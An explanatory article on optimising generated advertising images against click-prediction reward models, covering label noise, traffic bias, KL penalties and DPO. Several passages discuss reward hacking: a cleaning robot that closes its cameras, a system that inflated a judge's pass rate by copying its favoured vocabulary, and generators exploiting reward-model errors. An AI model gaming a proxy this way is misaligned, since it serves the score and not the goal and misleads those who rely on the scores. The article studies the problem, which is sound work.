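# Optimising generated images for predicted clicks: how the score drifts from the goal and how preference pairs limit it

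## Clicks, generated advertising images and the goal behind them

Online shops now use image generators to make advertisements for their products. A generator takes a seller's plain product photograph, keeps the product unchanged and adds a new background. The shop wants people to click on the advertisement, so engineers train the generator on records of which images people clicked in the past. During this training, the images can get steadily higher scores from the software that rates them while serving the shop's purpose less well.

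Suppose a shop sells running shoes and lipstick, and photographs both against plain white. An image generator adds a running track at dawn behind the shoes and a dressing table with a mirror behind the lipstick. Each display of a picture to a user is an impression, and the click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. If 1,000 impressions of the shoe picture bring 30 clicks, its CTR is 3%. A problem arises if the generator learns that running tracks attract clicks and puts one behind the lipstick too. This example is based on a warning in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) that sports backgrounds may raise the CTR of athletic shoes and then appear behind cosmetics.

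In their system the generator has two parts. A prompt model (a language model that also takes images as input) writes a description of a background from the product's photograph and details. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, then follows that description to fill in only the area outside the product. *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that without this restriction, the image model might turn a seller's shoes into socks or a hat. Training therefore changes only the background of the lipstick advertisement.

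### Why a shop predicts clicks instead of counting them

The shop would need many impressions to compare every candidate image by counting clicks online. Suppose two backgrounds for the shoes have true CTRs of 3.00% and 3.15%, a relative difference of 5%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the standard sample-size formula gives about 200,000 impressions of each picture to tell them apart reliably. During the test, half of the users see the weaker picture. Yang and colleagues also worry that putting many poor candidates online uses up impressions that better images could have had.

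Training multiplies the number of impressions needed. The procedure of Chen and colleagues generates two new images per product in each of five rounds, so their training set of about 32,000 product samples requires about 320,000 images. Showing each image 1,000 times would take 320 million impressions, and 1,000 is still far too few to separate close competitors. Their one-week online experiment collected a little over 10 million impressions, while the training itself took about 20 hours.

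Engineers therefore use a reward model, which they train on feedback data to score or compare outputs in place of the people who gave the feedback. Here the feedback is the shop's log of impressions and clicks. Given two pictures of the same running shoes, the reward model estimates which one would have the higher CTR, and no customer has to see either.

A ready-made score for beauty does not measure how well an advertising image attracts clicks. *Measuring And Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Khurana and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual scores for aesthetics and general human preference fail to capture how viewers engage with marketing images. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four automatic judges of image quality disagreed with one another, and their rankings did not match the clicks.

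A learned reward is a compromise that some engineers avoid. Zhang and colleagues considered earlier reward models too inaccurate to rely on, so they put their images online and built 68,704 training comparisons from the resulting clicks. They acknowledge that collecting more of this data means generating more images, using more traffic and waiting longer. These are constraints even for a team at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, whose experiment drew on about 20 million impressions.

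### Pairs, a frozen copy and a distance

The comparisons are preference pairs, each consisting of two alternatives and a label for the preferred one. A pair for the lipstick might hold the descriptions "dressing table in soft light" and "running track at dawn", with the label on the one whose image the reward model rates higher. Training then makes the preferred description more probable relative to the other.

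Engineers freeze a copy of the model before preference training begins so that they can track how much the model changes. This copy is called the reference model. For example, comparing the two models would show if the trained model often writes "running track" for a lipstick when the reference model hardly ever would.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on the change. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to a description y of one product's background, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

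KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible descriptions. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they part. Suppose the reference model writes a sports background for the lipstick 2% of the time and the trained model 40% of the time. With all descriptions sorted into just those two classes, sports and other, the divergence is 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.02) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.98), or about 0.90.

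KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, but not whether the change was good. If the same share of probability had moved to marble washstands, which suit a lipstick well, the result would also be 0.90. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) adds that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while the divergence stays low.

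### The systems so far

Research on clicks and generated images has a short history. In 2024 Yang and colleagues, at the online marketplace Shopee, presented CG4CTR, which repaints backgrounds, ranks the results by predicted click-through rate and uses the ranking to retrain the components that made them. Khurana and colleagues presented EngageNet at the ICLR conference in 2025. The model predicts viewers' engagement with images, drawing on a collection of 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts, and they used its predictions as a reward for Stable Diffusion. The same year Chen and colleagues, most of them at JD.com, published CAIG, which builds both the prompt model and the reward model from a multimodal language model and adds training pairs that tie the background to the product. In February 2026 Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *One Size, Many Fits*, sorted users into groups for each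 product and trained one generator to make a different image for each group. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues trained a model to suggest edits to existing advertisements instead of generating images from scratch, and used real clicks to evaluate the results.

Three of these five systems come from JD.com and a fourth from Shopee. The companies measured clicks on their own traffic, and outsiders cannot repeat those measurements, so even large click results deserve some caution.

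### Three quantities and two gaps

A "better" advertising image can be better in predicted click preference, measured CTR or the intended goal, and the three are easily confused. The predicted click preference is the reward model's output. The measured CTR is the rate recorded in the logs after real users have seen the image. The intended goal is to attract people who want the lipstick while showing it properly. Training against a reward model optimises only the predicted preference, so the other two may not improve with it.

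Predicted clicks can differ widely from actual clicks. The reward model of Chen and colleagues picked the image with the higher measured CTR in 58.6% of pairs on JD.com's data and 56.2% on a public dataset, where random guessing would give 50%. A model that is wrong on about two pairs in five can still push a generator in the right direction if its mistakes are evenly spread, because they largely cancel out over many pairs. But if the model consistently overrates images with running tracks, it will favour one for the lipstick every time, the shop will put the picture online, and users may well scroll past it. The measured CTR will then show that the score has drifted away from the clicks.

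Khurana and colleagues offer a public ranking of image generators, the Engagement Arena, which uses EngageNet as the evaluator. A high rank means high predicted engagement. Because the ranking relies only on the reward model, it cannot show whether the images would in fact get more clicks or likes. This is a particular problem for generators trained on EngageNet's reward.

The gap between clicks and the goal would remain even with a flawless reward model. Suppose the lipstick on the running track does draw clicks, from people who wonder why it is there or mistake it for sports equipment, but they leave once they see it is a lipstick. The CTR is high, as predicted, but the shop has gained little and annoyed some visitors. Chen and colleagues make this point when they write that disharmonious backgrounds "mislead users and lead to poor shopping experiences".

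Overall CTR can also hide a poor result for one group of users. Lu and colleagues show that younger and older users want different, often conflicting, images of the same shoes, such as sports fields and natural scenes, which are hard to combine in one picture. In an invented example, younger users account for 70% of impressions and click on the sports field at 4% and the natural scene at 3%, while older users click at 2% and 3.5%. The sports field wins overall, with 3.40% against 3.15%, so the shop shows every older customer the picture that suits them worse. The CTR is measured correctly, but it is a poor proxy for the goal if the goal includes those customers.

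The score can therefore drift from the goal because it predicts clicks badly or because clicks are a poor measure of the goal. Measuring more clicks exposes the first problem but does nothing about the second. The online tests at JD.com do not settle which problem the lipstick example shows. Both Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had professionals check that product and background fitted together before any image went online, so we can learn very little from their click figures about how users would have responded to mismatched images.

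### Goodhart's law, over-optimisation and reward hacking

The general problem is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. Strathern credited the law to Goodhart by way of an earlier book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

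Goodhart's own version of his law fits the shop rather well. Suppose that, in the logs, advertisements with running tracks get more clicks. This regularity holds because sellers put tracks behind running shoes and seldom behind anything else. Once a generator puts tracks behind every product to get more clicks, the condition that made the regularity true is gone.

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of the goal. Here the proxy is the predicted click preference. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still serves the goal. Gao and colleagues described how, in language models, the true reward typically rises and then falls during training while the proxy keeps rising. (Their "true" reward came from a larger reward model standing in for people, because human labels were too expensive.) In the shop, early rounds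 of training might remove clutter from the lipstick pictures, which helps everyone, and only later rounds might add the running track. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes over-optimisation as occurring when Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) and J(t+1) < J(t), where Ĵ is the average proxy score, J is the average true quality and t is the training step.

Reward hacking, the wider term, means raising the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors or omissions, whether or not quality falls. The standard example, which Amodei and colleagues devised in 2016 and which reappears in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras. The robot can do this from the first day, without a long decline beforehand. Reward hacking can also leave quality unchanged. Wahi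 reports a language-model system in which a change to the instructions raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% only by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. The equivalent for the shop would be a reward model that overrates red petals and a generator that scatters them around every lipstick, with no effect on customers.

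Sources disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from the work of Gao and colleagues that too much training with a flawed scoring system will eventually lower a model's real quality while its scores rise. Wahi objects that this depends on the flaw, and gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Such a proxy is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm, however many the system compares. Likewise, a reward model that overstated the CTR of every shoe picture by one percentage point would do no harm when used to choose between them.

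Wahi's objection seems right, and it narrows the errors to worry about to those that favour some backgrounds over others. A reward model can learn these errors from the same click logs that make it useful.

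## Turning click logs into a reward model

A shop's click log has one line per impression, with the image, the product and whether the user clicked. Chen and colleagues used one month of these logs to calculate the click-through rate (CTR) of 3.4 million advertising images for a million products. They paired images of the same product, labelled the one with the higher CTR as the winner, and trained CAIG's reward model on these pairs.

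A pair is weak evidence if few users saw the images or if the CTRs are almost equal, so Chen and colleagues set minimums. In the training pairs, each image had at least 50 impressions and the two CTRs differed by more than 1% in relative terms. This excludes a pair with CTRs of 3.00% and 3.02%, for example. The test pairs had stricter limits of 1,000 impressions and a 5% difference. This left 1.15 million pairs for training and 1,528 for testing. Applying the same limits to a public dataset from *A Hybrid Bandit Model with Visual Priors for Creative Ranking* (2021) left 890,000 pairs for training and 1,034 for testing. That dataset has 1.2 million images of 500,000 products, with about ten days of clicks for each image.

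### Two images in one picture

CAIG's reward model starts from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, an open multimodal language model with about seven billion parameters. Before using any click data, Chen and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million e-commerce examples of describing products and backgrounds, writing product titles and writing prompts for image generators. The prompt model also starts from this trained version, so the two may share some weaknesses.

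To compare two advertisements for the lipstick, the system joins them side by side into a single picture. It adds a question that includes the lipstick's title, category and other details and asks, for example, which half "will bring more click-through rate". The model turns the picture and the text into a sequence of vectors. The later steps use only the last vector, h, because it can draw on everything before it in the sequence.

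Two small output layers, called heads, read h. The classification head produces two probabilities that add up to 1, one for each image having the higher CTR. The regression head predicts the CTR of each image separately. Each head has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_CE = −Σ ln p(winner)

L_point = (1/N) · Σ [ (ĉ₁ − c₁)² + (ĉ₂ − c₂)² ]

L_reward = 1 · L_CE + 0.5 · L_point

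Here p(winner) is the probability that the classification head gives to the image with the higher measured CTR, c₁ and c₂ are the measured CTRs, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the predicted ones, and N is the number of pairs. The regression head helps the model learn. After training, the system uses only the classification head to choose between images.

How much the regression head helps depends on whether CTRs enter the formula as fractions or percentages, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose two shoe pictures have CTRs of 3.0% and 2.0%, the regression head predicts 2.8% and 2.5%, and the classification head gives a probability of 0.6 to the picture with the higher CTR. The classification loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. The regression head adds a negligible 0.00001 to the loss if the CTRs are fractions (0.030 and 0.020), but about 0.15 if they are percentages (3.0 and 2.0).

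Chen and colleagues wrote thirteen versions of the question. Some ask which image is "more suitable for the product" or represents it better, without mentioning clicks, but the label is always the image with the higher CTR. The reward model is therefore trained to treat the image with the higher CTR as the more suitable one, with no separate training on what suits the product.

Chen and colleagues added the reward model's parts one at a time and measured pair accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model picks the winner.

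| Version of the reward model | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA without the e-commerce examples | 53.3% |
| With the e-commerce examples | 54.4% |
| With a classification head instead of a written answer | 56.4% |
| With the product caption | 57.3% |
| With further product information | 58.2% |
| With the regression head | 58.6% |

The classification head produced the largest single gain, 2.0 percentage points. The regression head added 0.4 points, or about six of the 1,528 test pairs. A score of 58.6% on that many pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. All six versions were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests, but six pairs are still very few. The total gain of 5.3 points, or about 80 pairs, is much less likely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues have released the trained reward model,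 its test set and an evaluation script for academic use, so others can at least repeat this measurement.

### Why both images show the same product

People click on some products far more often than on others, whatever the background. Chen and colleagues give the example of water bottles and office chairs. A simple way to describe this is to treat the CTR of image i for product p as a product effect multiplied by an image effect. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

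ln CTR(p, i) = a(p) + b(p, i)

The term a(p) covers everything that makes people click on product p regardless of the picture, such as its price and popularity. The term b(p, i) is what image i adds for that product. For two images of the same product, subtraction gives

ln CTR(p, 1) − ln CTR(p, 2) = b(p, 1) − b(p, 2),

and the product effect is gone.

Suppose the lipstick has a CTR of 1.0% on a bare shelf and 1.1% on a dressing table, and the shoes have 4.0% in a cluttered garage and 4.4% on a running track. A model trained on single images would score the garage almost four times as high as the dressing table, and might favour garages even for lipstick. If each pair shows the same product, the difference in log CTR is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, both between the dressing table and the shelf and between the running track and the garage. The relative thresholds that Chen and colleagues use also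 make sense, because a 5% difference is then equally large for a popular product and an unpopular one.

Adding product information raised the reward model's pair accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%. Both images in a pair have the same product title, so the title would not help choose between them if a background had the same effect on every product. If the gain is real, the reward model uses the title to match backgrounds to products, which should prevent combinations such as a lipstick on a running track. A gain of under two points is a weak safeguard, but the test may understate the title's value because it used existing advertisements, where absurd combinations are presumably rare.

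*AgenticGen* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of pairwise and single-item training, using advertising videos. On a validation set balanced by impressions, a model trained to predict the performance of one video at a time reached 52.92% accuracy, while a pairwise model reached 60.85%. The pairwise model uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each video a score s and sets the probability that the first video wins at 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so anything that adds equally to both, such as the appeal of the product, cancels here too. The product and its context were still useful inputs, as they were for CAIG, since accuracy was 56.55% with features from the video alone.

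### Predicting the response to a single image

*Measuring And Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* describes EngageNet, which works without pairs. It takes one image from a company's tweet and predicts the number of likes on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the company's other tweets. This adjustment removes some of the advantage of famous brands, much as pairing removes the advantage of popular products. The model also receives the company's name, the date, a description of the image, tags, and the image's colours and tones with the area they cover. Likes are a different response from clicks, and users can like a picture without being interested in the product.

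Khurana and colleagues filtered the collection of 168 million tweets before training. They kept tweets from 2018 to early 2023, left out news and sports accounts, and required at least 50 characters of text and no media other than images. They also dropped accounts with 1,000 tweets or fewer and took at most 2,000 tweets from any account. This left 365,129 tweets from 592 of the original 10,135 accounts. Many tweets contain several images, and each image receives equal credit for the likes, even if people liked the tweet for only one of them.

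EngageNet's training set adds about 120,000 deliberate mismatches to these 837,532 images, each pairing a popular tweet with an unrelated image and a made-up score between 5 and 15. These train EngageNet to give lower scores to images that do not fit their context. CAIG's reward model has no comparable training data. A shop could add a picture of the lipstick on a running track and give it a low score, but that score would not come from measured clicks. Adding the mismatches raised EngageNet's correlation with actual likes only from 0.61 to 0.62, but the test tweets had their own images, so they were a poor test of whether the model had learned to detect mismatches.

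EngageNet's correlation of 0.62 is far higher than the 0.03 to 0.07 of the usual scores for beauty and human preference. If predictions and likes follow roughly normal distributions, it corresponds to ordering about 71% of random pairs of posts correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with CAIG's 58.6%, because random pairs of posts usually differ in company, date and subject, which makes them easier to order. Without the company and the date, the correlation fell to about 0.45, or roughly 65% of pairs. An image generator cannot change the company or the date, so the part of EngageNet's accuracy that comes from them does not help it choose a background.

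Khurana and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 for their "oracle" version, which they use to score image generators in their public ranking. They trained this version on the test data as well, so the figure mostly reflects its fit to posts in its training data. For new images, 0.62 is the better guide. In a separate study, people chose the more appealing and engaging of two generated images, and EngageNet's ranking matched their choices 64% of the time. This is weak evidence about likes, since the same paper cites research in which expert marketers' judgements were poor predictors of how well advertisements performed.

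### Later attempts

Zhang and colleagues trained their editing system on real clicks, but they also built a click predictor to test which features of an image matter. They defined 51 visual attributes, from the shooting angle to the age of the model, and had a multimodal language model record them for over 550,000 JD.com advertisements. They discarded 14 attributes, mostly because the labels were unreliable or too few images had the feature. For the other 37, they first normalised the CTR within each product, which serves the same purpose as pairing.

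They then used an analysis of variance to check whether average CTR differed between the values of an attribute, such as warm and cool backgrounds. They also used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate how much each attribute helped to predict CTR alongside all the others. They kept attributes that were significant at the 5% level or accounted for over 5% of the forest's total importance, with some exceptions for overlapping or unstable attributes. This left 28 attributes. Font effects had the largest share of the importance at 9.45%, followed by background colour tone at 8.29%.

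These percentages add up to 100% across the 37 attributes, so each one is an attribute's share of the forest's predictive power, not the share of CTR variation the forest explained. With half a million images, even weak relationships can be statistically significant. The presence of a human model was significant at the 0.1% level but had only 0.14% of the importance. Harmony between background and product, the attribute closest to the lipstick problem, was significant and had 4.69%. Harmony and clicks are therefore related in these advertisements, but Zhang and colleagues report only the strength of the relationship, not its direction, so a clashing background might attract or lose clicks.

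Zhang and colleagues' predictor picked the image with the higher CTR in 58.49% of 9,887 test pairs from the images alone, in 59.46% with all 51 attributes added as text, and in 59.56% with the selected 28. The difference between 51 and 28 attributes is about ten pairs, so the selection shortened the list without noticeably improving the predictions. They showed the model every pair in both orders because it can otherwise come to favour the image on the left.

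General-purpose models do no better than chance. Chen and colleagues got results near 50% from GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4V. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini in 2026 and got scores between 47.6% and 49.9%. GPT scored 47.58% when given only images, which is probably too far below 50% to be chance. Unless unusable answers counted as errors, GPT seems to slightly favour the images that JD.com's customers click less.

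Knowing who sees the image may help more than describing the image better. Lu and colleagues built a group-aware reward model from three weeks of logs covering 40 million users. For each product, they sorted users into at most five groups, using attributes such as age, purchasing power and sensitivity to promotions, and how these relate to the product's title. They summarised each group by its centre and ten further points, most of them far from the centre, so that the summary also reflects unusual members. The reward model receives this summary before the two images and the text, and predicts which image has the higher CTR in that group. Without the summary, it would be the same as CAIG's reward model.

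Lu and colleagues report a "4.7% improvement in Pair Accuracy over CAIG" on more than 1,200 image pairs, but it is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. If CAIG's model also scored 58.6% on these pairs, the new model would score 63.3% with a gain of 4.7 points, or 61.4% with a relative gain of 4.7%. Chen and colleagues write "+1.1%" for a gain of 1.1 points, and several people worked on both papers, which favours points. But Lu and colleagues use the same notation for relative gains in CTR, so it is safer to assume a gain of about three to five points.

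| Predictor | Items compared | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, public data | Advertising images | 1,034 | 56.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, JD.com data | Advertising images | 1,528 | 58.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 28 attributes | Advertising images | 9,887 | 59.56% |

These scores come from different test sets, so the order of the rows is not a ranking, but the scores are strikingly close. *AgenticGen* attributes its moderate accuracy partly to missing information about users, such as their past behaviour, which the click predictors in live advertising systems have. Another likely reason is that many of the labels are wrong.

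### How often the label is wrong

Suppose the lipstick's true CTR is 1.5% on a marble washstand and 1.65% on a dressing table. That 10% improvement would be valuable to a shop, but with 50 impressions each, the expected numbers of clicks are only 0.75 and 0.83. In about 36% of such comparisons the two pictures tie, usually because nobody clicked on either, and the pair is removed for falling below the minimum CTR difference. The dressing table leads in about 53% of the rest, so the label favours the better picture only slightly more often than chance.

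With 1,000 impressions each, the dressing table leads in about 61% of untied comparisons. Requiring a 5% difference between the measured CTRs improves the labels only slightly, because a one-click difference is often enough to meet it. For example, 16 clicks is 6.7% more than 15.

This changes the meaning of a score of 58.6%. If every test pair resembled the lipstick example at 1,000 impressions, a perfect reward model, one that always picked the truly better image, would score only about 61%. More generally, let q be the share of labels that are right and r the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the truly better image. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, then

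measured accuracy = r · q + (1 − r) · (1 − q).

The next table shows what 58.6% would mean under this formula if every pair had the same two CTRs as the lipstick example.

| Impressions of each image | Labels that are right (q) | True accuracy (r) behind a score of 58.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | nearly 90% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 64% |
| 50,000 | 97% | 59% |

So a score of 58.6% could belong to an excellent reward model or a mediocre one. The true figure is probably well below 90%, because the thresholds are minimums. Many images will have had far more than 1,000 impressions, and many pairs will differ in CTR by more than 10%. If the true CTRs were 1.5% and 3%, the label would be right almost every time after 1,000 impressions per image. To narrow the range, Chen and colleagues would have to report how many impressions the test images typically had, or the pair accuracy at different numbers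 of impressions.

A significance test is a stricter filter than a minimum number of impressions. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a study of headlines, measures pair accuracy only on pairs whose click rates differ significantly at the 5% level. Of its 4,305 test experiments, 2,892 (67%) contain such a pair, and each of these contributes the pair with the clearest difference. The lipstick pictures, with 1,000 impressions each, would need to differ by about eleven clicks to pass. This filter makes the labels much less noisy but removes the hard cases, so accuracy on these headlines is not comparable with the 58.6% on advertising images.

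Noise in the training pairs does less damage. It inflates the washstand's measured CTR in some pairs and the dressing table's in others, and over 1.15 million pairs most of this cancels out. Noise affects the regression head more, because the head has to match the measured rates themselves. An image with a true CTR of 1.5% and 50 impressions has a 47% chance of getting no clicks, in which case the head is trained to predict a CTR of zero.

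### How the shop's choices shape the log

Collecting more clicks reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that arises when the shop shows two images under different conditions. Both images show the same product, so the product's effect on clicks cancels out. The page, time of day and kind of user may still differ, and any effect they have on clicks then looks like an effect of the image.

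Suppose users click on 4% of lipstick advertisements with a bare shelf in the image on a product page, and 1% on the home page. Replacing the shelf with a dressing table raises both rates by a tenth, to 4.4% and 1.1%. But the shop shows the dressing table mostly on the home page (80% of its impressions) and the bare shelf mostly on the product page (also 80%). In the log, the dressing table then has a CTR of 1.76% and the shelf 3.4%. The worse image has almost twice the CTR, even with ample impressions, so the reward model learns to score bare shelves higher.

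Placement also matters at JD.com, where Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of their edits on CTR varied from page to page. They list traffic allocation among the reasons why comparing CTRs across products is misleading. Normalising CTR within each product corrects for some products getting better traffic than others, but not for one image getting better traffic than another image of the same product.

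Traffic is rarely equal, because shops often let software decide which image to show. *A Hybrid Bandit Model with Visual Priors for Creative Ranking* treats this choice as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The software tries out several images (exploration) and gives more impressions to those that do well (exploitation). Chen and colleagues used a bandit model to display images in their own online experiment. This is a sensible way to earn clicks, but it makes the measured CTRs less reliable. If the dressing table happens to get no clicks in its first 60 impressions, the software may stop showing it. Its CTR then stays at zero, and 60 impressions are enough for it to enter Chen and colleagues' training set. An image that starts out lucky keeps being shown until its CTR settles near the true value. The test set requires at least 1,000 impressions, so it contains mainly images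 that the software kept showing, and testing on it reveals little about errors of this kind.

EngageNet has a similar problem. Companies decide when to post which image, and Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that outside events and viral trends affect likes in ways they did not model. If a company posts a picture during a big sale, likes caused by the sale are attributed to the picture.

The headline experiments avoid part of this problem. All headlines in a comparison belong to the same article and appear with the same image and opening paragraph, so the headline is the only content that varies. A shop could do something similar by choosing at random between the lipstick pictures for a small share of its traffic, on the same pages and days. It would then train the reward model on those impressions alone. The shop would lose a few clicks by showing weaker pictures more often.

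Even if images are displayed at random, click logs can't be used to measure the appeal of images that were never on offer. JD.com requires square advertisements, so Zhang and colleagues had to drop aspect ratio from their attributes. They could not have learned from these logs whether a tall picture would get more clicks, however much data they had. The same problem is less obvious with backgrounds. Sellers seldom put running tracks behind anything but shoes, so the log has hardly any clicks on a lipstick in front of one, but the reward model will still give a probability if the generator produces such a picture.

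## Training the generator against the reward

CAIG's prompt model receives no click data during training. It writes the descriptions used to generate two new pictures, and its only feedback is which picture the reward model rates higher.

### The loop for one lipstick

The system gives the prompt model the lipstick's photograph and one of eight wordings of the same request, with the product's caption filled in. The prompt model writes two descriptions, perhaps "dressing table in soft light" and "running track at dawn". Stable Diffusion turns each into a picture with the help of ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image model follow a given layout, such as the outline of an object. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, and each time the system puts the lipstick back in its place:

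x_t ← (1 − M) · x_t + M · x_o

Here x_t is the picture at step t and x_o is the original product photograph, both in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works on. M is a mask that equals 1 on the product and 0 elsewhere.

The reward model, with its weights fixed, compares the two pictures. The system stores the description behind the winner as y⁺ and the other as y⁻. This preference pair does not record the margin, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 95% one. A good description can also lose to a worse one if the random noise happens to produce an ugly picture.

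In each of five rounds (epochs), Chen and colleagues collected one pair for each of their 32,000 product samples, then updated the prompt model on all the pairs. Each round used new descriptions. The process took less than two seconds of processor time per image on eight A100 graphics processors.

The prompt model writes new descriptions in every epoch, so the pairs change as the model changes. Suppose 2% of its lipstick descriptions initially include a sports background, such as a running track. Only about 4% of lipstick pairs then compare a sports background with another kind. If the share of descriptions with a sports background grows to 40%, 48% of pairs make that comparison, and a mistaken preference for sports backgrounds affects the training twelve times as often.

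The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction is the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096. If r is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, but it does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays close to the original.

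Chen and colleagues could also have trained Stable Diffusion, but they trained only the prompt model because they found that changing the description altered the image's content much more than fine-tuning the image model did. They give no figures for this comparison. The researchers who built an earlier system, Parrot, had found the same.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

CAIG updates the prompt model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The method starts from an objective that rewards high scores and charges for moving away from the reference model:

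maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the product's photograph and details, y is a description that the trained model π writes for it, r is the reward, and π₀ is the reference model. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π₀. If β were zero, the best strategy would be to always write the highest-scoring description.

For any β above zero, the best possible model has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes as the starting point of its derivation:

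π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each description's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible description, so the formula cannot be used directly. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry method uses only the difference between the two rewards, so β · ln Z(x), which is the same for both descriptions of a product, cancels. What remains is the probability of the observed preference in terms of quantities that a computer can calculate. Training replaces π* with the current model π and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

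L_DPO = −ln σ( β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · ln[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the dressing table becomes more probable, relative to the running track, than it was in the reference model.

When β is small, a slight preference can change the generator's output a lot. Suppose the reference model produces sports backgrounds 2% of the time, and they win 60% of comparisons with other backgrounds. The formula for π* then multiplies the odds of a sports background by 1.5^(1/β). The share of sports backgrounds rises from 2% to 3% with β = 1, to 13% with β = 0.2, and to 54% with β = 0.1.

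Chen and colleagues do not report their β, and in CAIG it limits the prompt model's movement less than this calculation suggests. If the reward model gives the track a 60% chance in every comparison, the track is labelled the winner every time, rather than 60% of the time. The loss then keeps falling as the probabilities of the two descriptions move further apart, so the number of epochs and the learning rate also affect how far the prompt model moves. CAIG adds a second loss term, PCPO, to tie the description to the product.

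*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. CAIG does use a reward model, though, to label the pairs, so any systematic errors in that model affect the labels. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by labelling pairs with real clicks. Lu and colleagues keep CAIG's setup and loss, but they also give the prompt model the user-group summary that their reward model receives, so that it can learn to write different descriptions for different groups.

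### Reinforcement learning on the writer

DPO uses only which of two outputs is preferred. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, instead generates several outputs for the same product, gives each a numerical score, and makes those above the group's average more probable. *AgenticGen* uses both methods for advertising videos, first DPO on logged preferences and then GRPO on newly generated drafts.

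Of the published examples, *CutAgent* (2026), which also plans advertising videos, describes its reward in the most detail. It ranks past advertisements within each product category by CTR and labels the bottom 30% low, the top 10% high and the rest middle. A classifier then predicts the label for each new plan. This prediction makes up 60% of the reward, correct formatting 25%, and difference from the other candidates 15%. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

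The classifier's score is easy to inflate because its input consists of product attributes, keywords, word frequencies and the order of the story's parts, and does not include the video. A plan can score higher by including words that were common in successful advertisements, even if the finished video is no better. The diversity term does not prevent this, since different plans can all contain the same words.

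### Training the image model

Click studies provide little evidence on training the image model by reinforcement learning. *Design Your Ad* (May 2026) lists only three earlier projects that align image generation directly with click preferences, by Chen et al., Yang et al. and Lu et al. The closest substitute is EngageNet, whose reward comes from likes rather than clicks.

Khurana and colleagues used EngageNet to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). DDPO treats generating a picture as a series of decisions, each of which produces a slightly cleaner picture from the text, the unfinished picture and the number of steps left. EngageNet scores the final picture, and the update makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. The image model receives only one number per picture, with no information about which parts of the picture affected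 the score.

Two other methods served as comparisons. One fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on popular images from the tweets, using the ordinary image-generation loss and no reward. The other left the model unchanged and replaced the caption of an unpopular image with the most similar caption from a popular one, if the two captions were similar enough. The table gives the predicted engagement, on a scale from 0 to 100, of images generated from the captions of unpopular tweets.

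| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Predicted engagement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with EngageNet | 40.2 | 3.7% |
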